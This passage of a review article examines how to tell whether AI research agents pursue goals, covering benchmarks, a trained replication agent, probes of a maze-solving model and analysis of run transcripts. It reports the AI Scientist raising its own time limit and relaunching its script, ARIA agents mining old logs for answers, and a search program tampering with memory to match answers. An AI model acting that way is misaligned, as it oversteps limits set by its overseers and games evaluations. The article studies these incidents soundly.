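Edwards and colleagues also trained a small network, AssayFormer, to choose genes based on the results so far. They trained it on 1,349 earlier screens, rewarding it for finding more hits than a version that could not see the results. It scored 4.83 alone, about the same as the best language models, but it gained much more from feedback than they did. Gemini found hits faster in the early rounds, then slowed down. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, the score rose to 5.67. In this combination, most of the learning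 from results takes place outside the language model.

Repeated feedback sometimes has no measurable benefit. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model could revise both a statistical predictor and the rule for choosing what to measure next. The system scored 0.391 for recovering good candidates with repeated feedback and 0.390 with a single recommendation from the model. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.012 to 0.013, so any benefit was probably small, though the paper does not claim the two versions are equivalent.

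### How a final score can mislead

A model can act on its results without improving its final score, for example by pursuing a gene family that contains no more hits, so a null result in the score does not prove that it ignored them. An experimenter can check by giving the model the same history with and without the true results and comparing the batches it chooses next. If the model uses the results, these batches should differ more than two batches chosen from identical histories, since a model's answers vary even when its input does not. In a comparison of this kind by Edwards and colleagues on one screen, AssayFormer's fourth batch contained 11 hits when it could see the earlier results and 7 when it could not.

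Selection by the loop can also hide whether the model learns. In the earlier example of a random generator, the highest of fifteen numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.94 whether or not the generator receives true scores. Now suppose that a second generator learns from its first five scores and draws its last ten numbers from the upper half of the range. The highest of its fifteen numbers is below $x$ only if all five early numbers and all ten later ones are, so its average is

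$$1 - \int_{1/2}^{1} x^5 (2x-1)^{10}\,dx \approx 0.96$$

Learning raised the average of the later proposals from 0.50 to 0.75 but raised the final result by only about 0.025. A scrambling test would need many more runs to detect the learning if it compared only the winning proposals than if it compared all of them.

Rising curves can mislead in the same way, because the best score so far and the total number of hits never fall and can rise steadily even when every choice is random. The number of hits in each new batch is more informative, but the easiest hits tend to come first, so a fall in that number does not prove that the model has stopped learning. Comparing runs with real and scrambled results solves this problem, since the model runs out of easy hits in both.

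### Measuring before building

Everitt and colleagues used block-stacking experiments to check whether models collect enough results to act on. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the findings are mainly of historical interest.

Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A model could take any number of measurements. If one block is 8 centimetres high and another is 9, a single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than 1%.

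The first of the four tasks was the two-block tower described earlier. In the second, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also had to build the towers while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

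As in the two-block task, Everitt and colleagues compared each model with a simulated builder that had the same skills. For the second task, they measured these skills by asking the model for one more way to arrange the blocks until it had no more, recording its errors in calculating a tower's height, and checking how often it picked the best of several arrangements.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first two may have fallen slightly short on tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was within the margin of error. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models when this was part of a larger task, so they were less goal-directed despite their greater skill.

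Everitt and colleagues found that every model they tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built towers that were not the best possible. The length of the conversation does not fully explain this, because Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

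In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of four blocks once, measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each, and built the tallest possible tower. The first readings determined which blocks it measured again, so its choices did depend on its results. The two runs differed in how much evidence the model gathered before acting.

Another test examined how models respond to a setback. They had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but it collapsed at a certain height, and they could then rebuild it or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness generally built higher towers, although the Gemini models were an exception. No outer loop restarted the models, so they decided themselves whether to try again. But the number of actions a model takes can be a poor measure of persistence. When the task was to measure a single block, some weaker models got stuck repeating the same command,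 and Everitt and colleagues point out that a count cannot distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

In the two-block task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in the system prompt to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its measuring skill should have allowed. This is hard to reconcile with its nearly full goal-directedness on the same task, unless most of the shortfall came from the runs with five blocks.

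Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented replies from the environment instead of waiting for them. Many current research systems use such models, so the 2025 rankings are weak evidence about those systems.

### Discovering invented laws

Scrambling removes the information from the results but leaves prior knowledge intact. ARIA's Albert benchmark does roughly the reverse. The model has to discover the laws of five simulated worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five laws that differ from Earth's, and three to six instruments for acting and measuring. A model that relied on textbook knowledge would mostly give wrong answers, so it has to run experiments and interpret the results to score well.

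ARIA kept the scaffold and the worlds fixed and varied the model, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores rose considerably over the six months before the report of June 2026. The best models were strong in different worlds:

- In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one.
- In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two.
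- In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and no model found some of them.

These results are strong evidence that recent models can learn from experiments within a suitable scaffold. The same loop found two chemical rules with one model and five with another, so the loop alone does not determine the outcome. But ARIA reported only the best of three runs for each world, which favours models with variable results. A model that solved a world completely in 30% of its runs would have a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. ARIA also did not penalise wrong rules, so adding guesses to a theory could not lower a model's score.

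Running times also differed considerably between models. The model can end a run itself, so some of the difference may come from how soon each model considered its theory complete. Some must also come from the models' speed.

In early runs, agents sometimes searched old logs and shared folders for the results of previous attempts. ARIA remarks that this is sensible, since old logs are useful evidence, but it made the runs useless as independent tests. A high score could have come from finding an answer instead of discovering a law, so ARIA then isolated the runs from one another.

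### Optimising a material with different tools

ARIA varied both the model and its configuration in Alloy, the material-mixing benchmark. Two OpenAI models and two Gemini models each made 50 attempts in each of four configurations. In the simplest, the model called the instruments directly. In the others, it could write and run programs, keep general advice from earlier attempts, or do both. ARIA prevented the model from storing specific recipes.

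The extra tools brought surprisingly little benefit. Some configurations reached similar scores but took very different amounts of time, and results often became more variable. The optimisers that models wrote sometimes helped and sometimes led to the long debugging loops mentioned earlier, and stored advice could be out of date. ARIA concludes that more scaffolding is not automatically better and that the model, tools, memory and failure handling all interact. It reports the scores as box plots and does not estimate those interactions statistically.

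If the model writes an optimiser, that also changes what a scrambling test would measure. The results go into a program that chooses the next mixture by a fixed rule, and the model may never read them. False results would then lead to worse mixtures whether or not the model interpreted them, so an experimenter would have to scramble the results shown to the model separately from the data given to the program.

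## Evidence from training and from the model's activations

Researchers can also keep the scaffold fixed and train the model further, or examine its activations while it works. If dispositions in the weights matter, further training should change how the system pursues its task, not only how good its candidates are. Few studies have tried either approach on research tasks.

### Training a model to replicate papers

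In the most relevant training experiment, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to redo published experiments. The resulting agent is called Faraday. Each task is a well-known paper with one results figure removed. The agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to regenerate the figure by running real experiments, often at a much smaller scale than the original. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

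The scaffold is a simple act-and-observe loop with five tools for handling files and running commands. The model can end the run at any time by answering without a tool call. Under its prompt, the model must delegate all coding to Codex, so it mostly decides which experiments to run and whether to trust the results. The prompt also includes an instruction to persist until the task is fully resolved.

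No simple program can score a replication, so Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. Codex then judges the replication, with access to the original figure and ten minutes to inspect and rerun the agent's code. The reward is the average of five marks between 0 and 1, which Codex gives for the figure's resemblance to the original, support for the paper's claim, faithful implementation, experimental effort and integrity.

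The effort score directly rewards retrying. In one rubric, an agent gets 0 if it stops after a single failed training run, and 1 if it notices a missing effect, adjusts the training and then runs the next condition. The agent never sees the rubric, but training on these rewards should make it more likely to continue after a failure.

The training method is a form of reinforcement learning that compares eight attempts at the same task. In simplified form, the training signal for turn $k$ of attempt $i$ is

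$$A_{i,k} = u_{i,k}\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\Big)$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $u_{i,k}$ is a weight that the judge gives to the turn. A positive signal makes what the model wrote in that turn more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If an attempt scores 0.7 and the other seven average 0.5, a turn with weight 2 gets a signal of 0.4. Training can therefore single out one good decision in a long run. When Falck and colleagues removed the weights late in training, the average reward collapsed after about 50 steps.

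### Faraday before and after training

Before training, the Qwen model directing Codex in this scaffold did worse than every other agent in the comparison, including GPT-5.5 working alone in Codex. After training, Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 60% of the test tasks. Its average score was 8% higher than GPT-5.5's and 6% higher than Claude's. It beat both on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had been trained on those. The scaffold and the coding tool stayed the same, so the improvement came from the weights.

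A better prompt might have had the same effect. To test this, Falck and colleagues ran 24 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote Codex's prompt after reading earlier attempts and the judge's comments. The final prompt tells the agent not to submit with more than about five minutes left, and calls this the most ignored rule because agents had been finishing with more than 40 minutes unused. This prompt barely improved the score, which fits the earlier finding that o1 often ended its replications early despite instructions to continue.

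Falck and colleagues conclude that prompting does not seem able to match the gain from training. But the comparison is uneven because they used about 1,900 attempts to rewrite the prompt and about 53,000 for training. They also optimised the prompt for Codex, not for the untrained Qwen model in Faraday's scaffold.

There is less evidence about behaviour than about scores. Falck and colleagues read the attempts in which Faraday led by the largest margins. In one, a small network failed to learn a timing task, and Codex, which Faraday was using as a tool, began to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and worked out a training procedure that succeeded. In another, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, whereas Codex alone, in its best attempt, measured everything once.

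These cases look like checking and retrying, but they come from comparisons of Faraday with other models in other scaffolds. The relevant comparison is with the same Qwen model before training, and for that pair the evidence is a difference in score. Counting reruns, checks and early stops in both versions would show whether training changed the model's persistence or mainly its choice of experiments.

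Falck and colleagues also claim that Faraday "has learned to value insights intrinsically". They base this on nine test tasks in which the quality of its figure rose in steps during the run, although Faraday never saw the judge's scores. But they chose the strongest of eight attempts at each task and plotted the best score so far, which cannot fall. The prompt also tells Faraday to evaluate and adapt. A model without Faraday's training might well produce similar curves with lower scores.

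The same kind of judge provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain may be specific to that kind of judge. Human experts who did not know which agent was which ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons. The comparisons covered only cases where the judge had already scored Faraday ahead by at least 0.2, so they don't establish that people prefer Faraday in general.

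Some of what Faraday learned carries over to new conditions. A version trained only with the weaker GPT-5.4 mini as its coding tool did better when given GPT-5.5 instead, with no further training. With up to eight hours and eight processors per task, Faraday beat Claude on five of eight tasks, though with only one run each. Falck and colleagues did not move the trained weights to a different scaffold, which would have tested the model hypothesis's boldest prediction.

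### Other comparisons of training stages

An ideal experiment would run the pretrained, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of one model in the same research scaffold. None of the studies discussed here does this, and few compare even two stages. *TableMind* (2025) comes close, although its agent answers questions about tables rather than doing research. It applied the same reinforcement learning to a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one. The instruction-tuned model learned more effectively, apparently because it did not have to learn from scratch how to follow a task.

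*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, on machine-learning competitions and compared it with models prompted in scaffolds. The trained model did considerably better than the untrained one in the AIDE scaffold. It also beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, in several scaffolds on 9 of 12 tasks. Training can evidently improve performance more than switching between existing scaffolds. But the study changed the weights and the scaffold together, so it cannot separate the effect of a trained disposition from that of the scaffold.

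### How a loop's work moves into the weights

Two studies of evolutionary search keep the scaffold fixed, and they also show how training can teach a model part of what a loop does. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the evolutionary program OpenEvolve on 371 optimisation tasks with a large Qwen model. They stored the prompt the model received and the program it wrote at each step, then trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on the steps that had raised the score. Inside search scaffolds, the trained models did 10.22% better on average on 22 new tasks than the same models without this training.

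One comparison suggests that the small models did not improve only by picking up the larger model's programming skill. When Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all the steps, including those that lowered the score, it did worse on three test problems than it had with no training. Training it only on the improvements, which the loop had selected by its rule of keeping what scores higher, made it better on all three.

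*ThetaEvolve* trains the model by reinforcement learning while the search is running. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on circle packing, then froze its weights and started a new search. This search progressed faster than one using the original model and reached a better result. On tasks the model had not trained on, its average results improved clearly and its best results slightly. *PACEvolve++* (2026) notes that training from one fixed starting program had worked less well than training inside the changing search. The model had presumably learned something about improving programs at different stages, not just how to begin.

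The earlier example of a random generator, whose loop kept the highest of fifteen numbers, shows what this transfer does to an ablation. Suppose someone trains the generator on the kept numbers until a single draw looks just like the old loop's output. The probability that a draw is below $x$ is then $x^{15}$ instead of $x$. Putting the trained generator back into the same loop gives the following averages:

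| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Highest of fifteen draws | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| Gain from the loop | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Lowest of fifteen draws | 0.06 | 0.80 |

An experimenter who removed the loop would correctly find that it matters a great deal in the first generation and very little in the second, even though its code is unchanged. In the second generation, the trained generator alone scores 0.88 on the capability measure of goal-directedness, which is what the whole system scored in the first.

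In the last row, the scorer has been changed to reward small numbers, so the loop keeps the lowest draw. The old system follows the new scorer almost perfectly. The trained one still produces large numbers, because its generator has learned the earlier goal. A real language model can be given a new goal in its prompt, and real training copies the loop's output much less completely. Even so, editing the loop's code gives less control as more of the selection moves into the weights.

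Which skills training transfers to the model depends on which decisions the model made during training. Lee and colleagues say the skill they want to transfer includes knowing when to backtrack. But their models only practised writing the next program, while the surrounding code chose the parent program and decided whether to continue. Such training can improve proposals, but it contains no examples of the model continuing after a failure when it could have stopped. Faraday's training covered whole runs, including the decision to end them, so it could also reinforce persistence.

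Training a model inside a scaffold may also give it a disposition that suits that scaffold better than others. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trained one Qwen model with three coding scaffolds, on software-repair tasks rather than research. Training improved the model's performance by 6.4, 5.8 and 9.4 percentage points, depending on the scaffold. Its responses became longer in all three, most of all in OpenHands SDK. If Anthropic did tune its 4.5 models for Claude Code, the large gain on CORE-Bench would be another effect of this kind. Training can therefore cause an interaction between model and scaffold, and a newer model may show a different one.

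### A model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through small mazes. The model reads the whole grid as text, with symbols marking its position, the walls and the goal. It answers with one of four moves, and code then updates the grid and prompts the model again.

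The model did worse on harder grids. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% with no inner walls to 67% in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues then mirrored, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which leave the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance, so it was not relying on accidental features of the layout.

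The researchers also added keys and doors to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal, which shows that it could pursue a subgoal. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time.

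Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model's attraction to the key comes from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. But it could also come partly or entirely from the prompt, which in these tasks explains at length how keys work and stresses that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. Running the same grids with a prompt that calls the key a harmless decoration would help distinguish these explanations.

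### Goal information in the activations

Arghal and colleagues used probes to find out what the model represents. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact, such as where the goal is, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. They trained a probe to predict what a square contained from the square's coordinates and the activations at the end of the prompt.

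A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe classified 39.1% correctly. The hidden-layer probe identified the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

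The picture changed once the model had written out its reasoning. The accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to predict. A second kind of probe tried to predict the next ten moves at once:

| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly more often before reasoning, at 7.3%. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the general layout towards the immediate choice. They compare these figures with random guessing, which would get one move right 25% of the time and five in a row about 0.1% of the time. This baseline is weak because paths often continue in a straight line, so guessing based only on which sequences of moves are common would also beat it.

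High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the goal, but not that the model uses this information to choose its moves. The prompt contains the whole grid, so a probe could find the goal even if the model had only retained some of what it read.

Arghal and colleagues tried to connect the information to the choice in two ways. First, they worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were right for the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong for the real grid, 57.9% were right for the decoded map. They infer that many failures come from an imprecise internal map of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. But the real grid predicted the moves better than the decoded map did, at about 87%. If the model acts on an internal map, the probe recovers only a rough version of it. Wrong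 moves can also match the decoded map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

The second attempt was *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of small grids with the agent or the goal in a different place, so that the best moves differed. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers at once did. At the positions where the model reads the grid, replacing every layer is almost the same as giving it a different grid, so this result does not show which activations carry the goal. The information may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues believe, or the model may choose its move in a way that the probes do not capture.

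Even a successful patch would not show where the goal comes from, because the probes find the goal stated in the prompt and the study examined only one model at one stage of training. To trace the goal to training, researchers would have to compare the activations of a pretrained model with those of its later versions on the same grids.

A grid world is also very different from a laboratory task. The model sees the whole grid from the start, so it has no hypotheses to test and no noisy measurements to repeat. When Arghal and colleagues hid the squares that the agent had not yet come near, which is closer to research, GPT-OSS-20B walked back and forth and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, had similar trouble, and the researchers left that version out of the main study. The model also can't give up in any of these grids, because it can only move, and the code prompts it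 for another move until it reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

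## Evidence from transcripts of research runs

Public arguments about whether research systems have goals of their own often start from a few striking lines in a *transcript*, the full record of a run's prompts, model text, tool calls and results. Unlike a final score, a transcript shows what the model had read before it acted. But it covers only one course of events, so a reader can see that an edit followed an error message without knowing whether the model would have made the edit anyway.

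### The AI Scientist incidents

The best-known case is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers released in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a fixed pipeline in which a model proposes ideas for changing a small machine-learning program, edits the program to test them, and writes up the results as a paper. The model makes its edits through a coding assistant called Aider. The models used were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced.

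The paper reports three kinds of unexpected edit:

- In one run, the model added a line to the experiment file that launched the same file again. The processes multiplied until a person stepped in.
- In another, it saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network's state, after every training update. The copies took up nearly a terabyte.
- In some runs that exceeded the time limit, it tried to lengthen the limit instead of shortening the experiment.

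In its announcement, Sakana AI called such incidents "bloopers" and wrote that the system sometimes tries to raise its chance of success by modifying and launching "its own execution script". Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, later helped retell the story in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes. *AI Finds A Way* adds that one edit raised the time limit from two hours to four. It describes the runs as taking place in a "controlled sandbox", an isolated environment for running code, whereas the 2024 paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing". If the 2024 description is right, the model had hardly any barrier to break out of.

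In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the incidents as a harmless early example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as computing power, storage and copies of themselves.

### What the scaffold sent after a failure

When an experiment crashed or ran out of time, the scaffold returned the error to Aider so that the model could fix the code. The scaffold allowed four attempts per experiment. The main prompt, which Lu and colleagues print in an appendix, contains the idea to test, the baseline results and the number of runs available, but no time limit. It also gives the command that the scaffold will run after each change, and requires the change to use that command format.

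A reader transcribed the model's explanation from a screenshot Sakana published. The model wrote that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds, and it proposed increasing the limit or adding a way to handle time-outs. The main prompt doesn't mention the time-out, so this information must have reached the model during the run.

A commenter on *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, nostalgebraist, read the released code and objected to how people had described the incidents. The code keeps the experiment file, which the model is supposed to edit, separate from the runner, which executes that file and enforces the limit. The edited limit in the screenshot uses a timing variable that appears in the experiment files but not in the runner. The model therefore seems to have edited the file it was asked to edit, and nothing in the released prompts prohibited changing the limit. The commenter also thinks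 the model misread the instruction about the command. A reader could take it to mean that the change itself should run the command, which is what the relaunching code did.

For this reconstruction, the commenter has to assume that the screenshots come from an earlier version of the code, because they match none of the released logs and none of the released experiment files contains such a time limit. Another reader called the objection overconfident for this reason. If the runner also enforced a limit in that earlier version, the model's edit would not have gained it any time.

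### Three explanations of the edits

The published accounts do not describe the behavior expected of a model acting on a lasting goal, such as gaining resources. Such a model should seek more time or storage even when nothing has gone wrong, look for the limit wherever people have put it, and keep trying after being told that the limit is fixed. The checkpoints come closest, since no account connects them to an error, but they used up storage without bringing the model any closer to a finished paper.

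A second explanation is that the model was just fixing an error. The script had timed out, and raising the limit is one of the two obvious ways to make that error disappear. Lu and colleagues report a similar case among the benefits of having few guardrails. They had forgotten to create the results folder in one set of experiments, and in every run that produced a paper, the model had noticed the error and fixed it. In both cases the model removed an obstacle to finishing, but the researchers had intended only the time limit, and they had not said so in the prompt.

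The retry loop is a third possible explanation. It sent errors back to the model without human review and stopped once the script ran. This favours any edit that makes the error go away, whatever the model's reasons. The loop also creates many opportunities for rare behaviour. The paper's main results cover 515 ideas that passed a novelty check. With up to five experiments per idea and four attempts at each, there could have been as many as 10,300 requests for edits, though the true number was lower because many experiments needed only one attempt. At that maximum, a strange edit that the model made only once in a thousand times would still appear about ten times.

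FunSearch provides some support for the loop explanation. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that its search found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed that memory to make the answer easier to match. Selection by score was enough to preserve this trick once it had appeared, so the winning program alone does not show that the model was trying to cheat.

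It seems most likely that the model changed the time limit as a repair, and that the loop gave it the opportunity. The relaunch looks like a misunderstanding and the checkpoints look like carelessness. Repair is still goal-directed in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because the model used the means it had to complete the task it had been given. The evidence does not support the claim that the model also brought a goal of its own. One commenter under *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* compares the model to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to get a failing test to pass. The commenter adds that removing a barrier people had set up is misaligned behaviour even when it comes from a shallow understanding of the task.

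A few records could settle most of the dispute:

- The experiment file just before the edit would show whether people had written the limit, or the model itself in an earlier attempt, and whether a comment explained its purpose.
- The complete text in the model's context would show whether anything asked it to respect the limit, or invited it to change it.
- A list of all time-outs, with the model's response to each, would give a rate for each of the four models.
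- Runs without a time-out would show whether the model ever raised the limit unprompted.

Without such records, nobody can tell how typical the incidents were. Lu and colleagues write only that the model tried to extend the limit "in some cases". The later collection by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 anecdotes that the researchers chose because the behaviour was surprising, so it shows what can happen but can't be used to estimate frequency.

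### Similar success rates with different errors

Counting events over many transcripts avoids this kind of selection. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) provides 558 transcripts of scientific tasks, ranging from looking up the molecular weight of aspirin to proposing a new use for an existing drug. Three leading models each performed the same 124 tasks with the same scaffold, prompt and tools. Language models judged the results.

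| Average per run | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged successful | 88.6% | 83.9% | 89.3% |
| Steps | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Steps with an error | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Changes of strategy | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The success rates do not differ significantly, but Claude had about 30 times as many errors as GPT-5.4. Only the model changed, so large differences in how models work may not show up in a final score. The comparison used only one scaffold, so the errors could reflect either a general trait of Claude or a poor match between Claude and this scaffold.

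The details suggest that Claude and the scaffold were poorly matched. Claude made 350 tool calls, nearly all of them to run Python code, and Bansal and Balaji count 308 cases of tool misuse. If each case was one failed call, almost nine in ten of Claude's calls failed. That would be extraordinary for a model that does well in other coding scaffolds. Such a high failure rate also suggests that Claude took most of its answers from what it already knew, since it would have learned little from the failed calls.

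Claude usually reached an answer after repeated errors, which could be a sign of persistence, but the runs were too short to test this well. Half of them had at most two steps. The prompt also prescribed a sequence of phases, from literature review to conclusion, so a hypothesis in the transcript may only mean that the model followed the template. From step 15, the scaffold nudged the model to conclude, and at step 30 it ended the run, so a model that stopped at step 16 might have continued without the nudge.

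The number of steps was as poor a guide to persistence here as in the block-measuring task. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and much weaker model, averaged 10.3 steps but only 1.7 tool calls per run in six runs with the same scaffold. It took more than twice as many steps as any of the leading models. The numbers of steps, errors and revisions did not predict success either. Bansal and Balaji trained several statistical models on them, and none was more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. That guess was right 69% of the time in their test, which does not fit an overall success rate of 87%, so the test may have used different labels.

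Some of the labels come from keyword matching. The software recorded a reasoning error when the model wrote a phrase such as "let me correct", so a model that states its corrections in the text gets more recorded errors than one that makes them without comment. Claude had three times as many recorded reasoning errors as GPT-5.4, although Bansal and Balaji emphasise that they made up 84% of GPT-5.4's errors and only 33% of Claude's. The success labels are also uncertain. Two language models rated the correctness of 60 transcripts with only moderate agreement (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and experts have not yet checked the ratings.

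### Direction and persistence in two research projects

Much longer transcripts come from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 for model calls and five days, later extended to six. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

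People set the questions, the budgets and the standard, but gave no hints about promising approaches. The model chose the hypotheses and decided when to drop them. The original authors found these hypotheses similar to their own first ideas. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests that could not have ruled them out. So within the limits of the question, the direction came mostly from the model.

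Agents in pilot runs had committed too early, so Kirgis and colleagues added a rule to the scaffold that prevented agents from starting to write for 48 hours unless a second model session judged their exploration sufficient. The agents still cut their exploration short. A written plan and a partly enforced rule were not enough to make the model explore for longer, though the rule's exception allowed it to stop.

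Both agents persisted at engineering, repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. They also kept revising, although the scaffold's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But the instructions had asked for reviews, and the agents mostly responded to fundamental criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than looking for a better answer to the research question.

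The end of the runs shows a similar division. Both agents finished before the original deadline with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they had been encouraged to use it. When the researchers added 24 hours, the agent working on personas began a nine-hour test of a new method. A message from people prompted the test, and the added time may have made it possible, since nine hours might not have fit before the original deadline. The other agent stopped again with two hours left and 59% of its budget unspent, much as older models stopped early when replicating papers.

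Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, and nearly all of them appeared again. This suggests that the failures are not specific to one pairing of model and scaffold. But the repeat changed the model and the scaffold together and kept the same task instructions, so it cannot show which of the three is responsible. It was also a single run. The researchers had the full logs and still disagree about whether the failures come from a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

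### A procedure for labelling steps

Readers can make more of a transcript if they separate what the model did from what asked it to do so. We propose the following procedure, which begins with a list of the steps that served the goal, such as running another test, repairing an error or looking for more resources. Each of these steps gets one of three labels:

- **Task prompt**, if the instructions at the start called for the step.
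- **Scaffold message**, if a later message from the control code called for it.
- **Neither**, if no text in the model's context called for it.

The reader has to quote the words that requested the step or label the step "neither". Ordinary tool output, such as a crash report, does not count as a request unless the scaffold adds one. Two people should label the same transcript separately, without knowing which model produced it, and report how often they agree.

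Under these rules, the longer time limit in the AI Scientist is labelled "scaffold message", because the scaffold returned the time-out for repair. The relaunch is labelled "task prompt" if the commenter's reading is right, and the checkpoints are labelled "neither". In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the rounds of review are labelled "task prompt". The nine-hour test is labelled "scaffold message" if the researchers' extension counts as part of the scaffold.

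A step labeled "neither" may come from a trained disposition, but the model might also be imitating an earlier step in the run or making a mistake. The other two labels are equally provisional, since a model might take a step the prompt asked for even without being asked.

### Deleting the suspected cause

To test a label, the experimenter restores the files and the model's context from just before the labelled step, deletes the words that supposedly caused it, and lets the model continue. Ríos-García and colleagues restored old runs in a similar way when they injected partial histories. Because a model's answers vary, the experimenter must repeat this many times, and run the unchanged context equally often. The original run must not count towards either total, because it was chosen for containing the step. If an action occurs in 1% of runs, 20 fresh runs will most likely not contain it.

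Here is an invented example. A system trains a small network under a limit of 60 minutes. The first experiment takes too long, and the scaffold reports a time-out and asks for a fix. The model raises the limit to 120 minutes. After the experiment finishes, the model repeats it twice with different random seeds, although nothing in its context asked for repetition. The raised limit gets the label "scaffold message" and the repetitions get "neither". The experimenter returns to the moment just before the model raised the limit and runs each version 20 times:

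| What the model receives (invented data) | Runs in which it raises the limit |
|---|---|
| The original context | 12 of 20 |
| The report of the time-out, without the request for a fix | 11 of 20 |
| The request for a fix, with no mention of time | 1 of 20 |
| The original context, plus a statement that the limit is fixed | 1 of 20 |
| The original context, given to another model | 2 of 20 |

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates in two versions with $n$ runs each, the standard error of their difference is approximately

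$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

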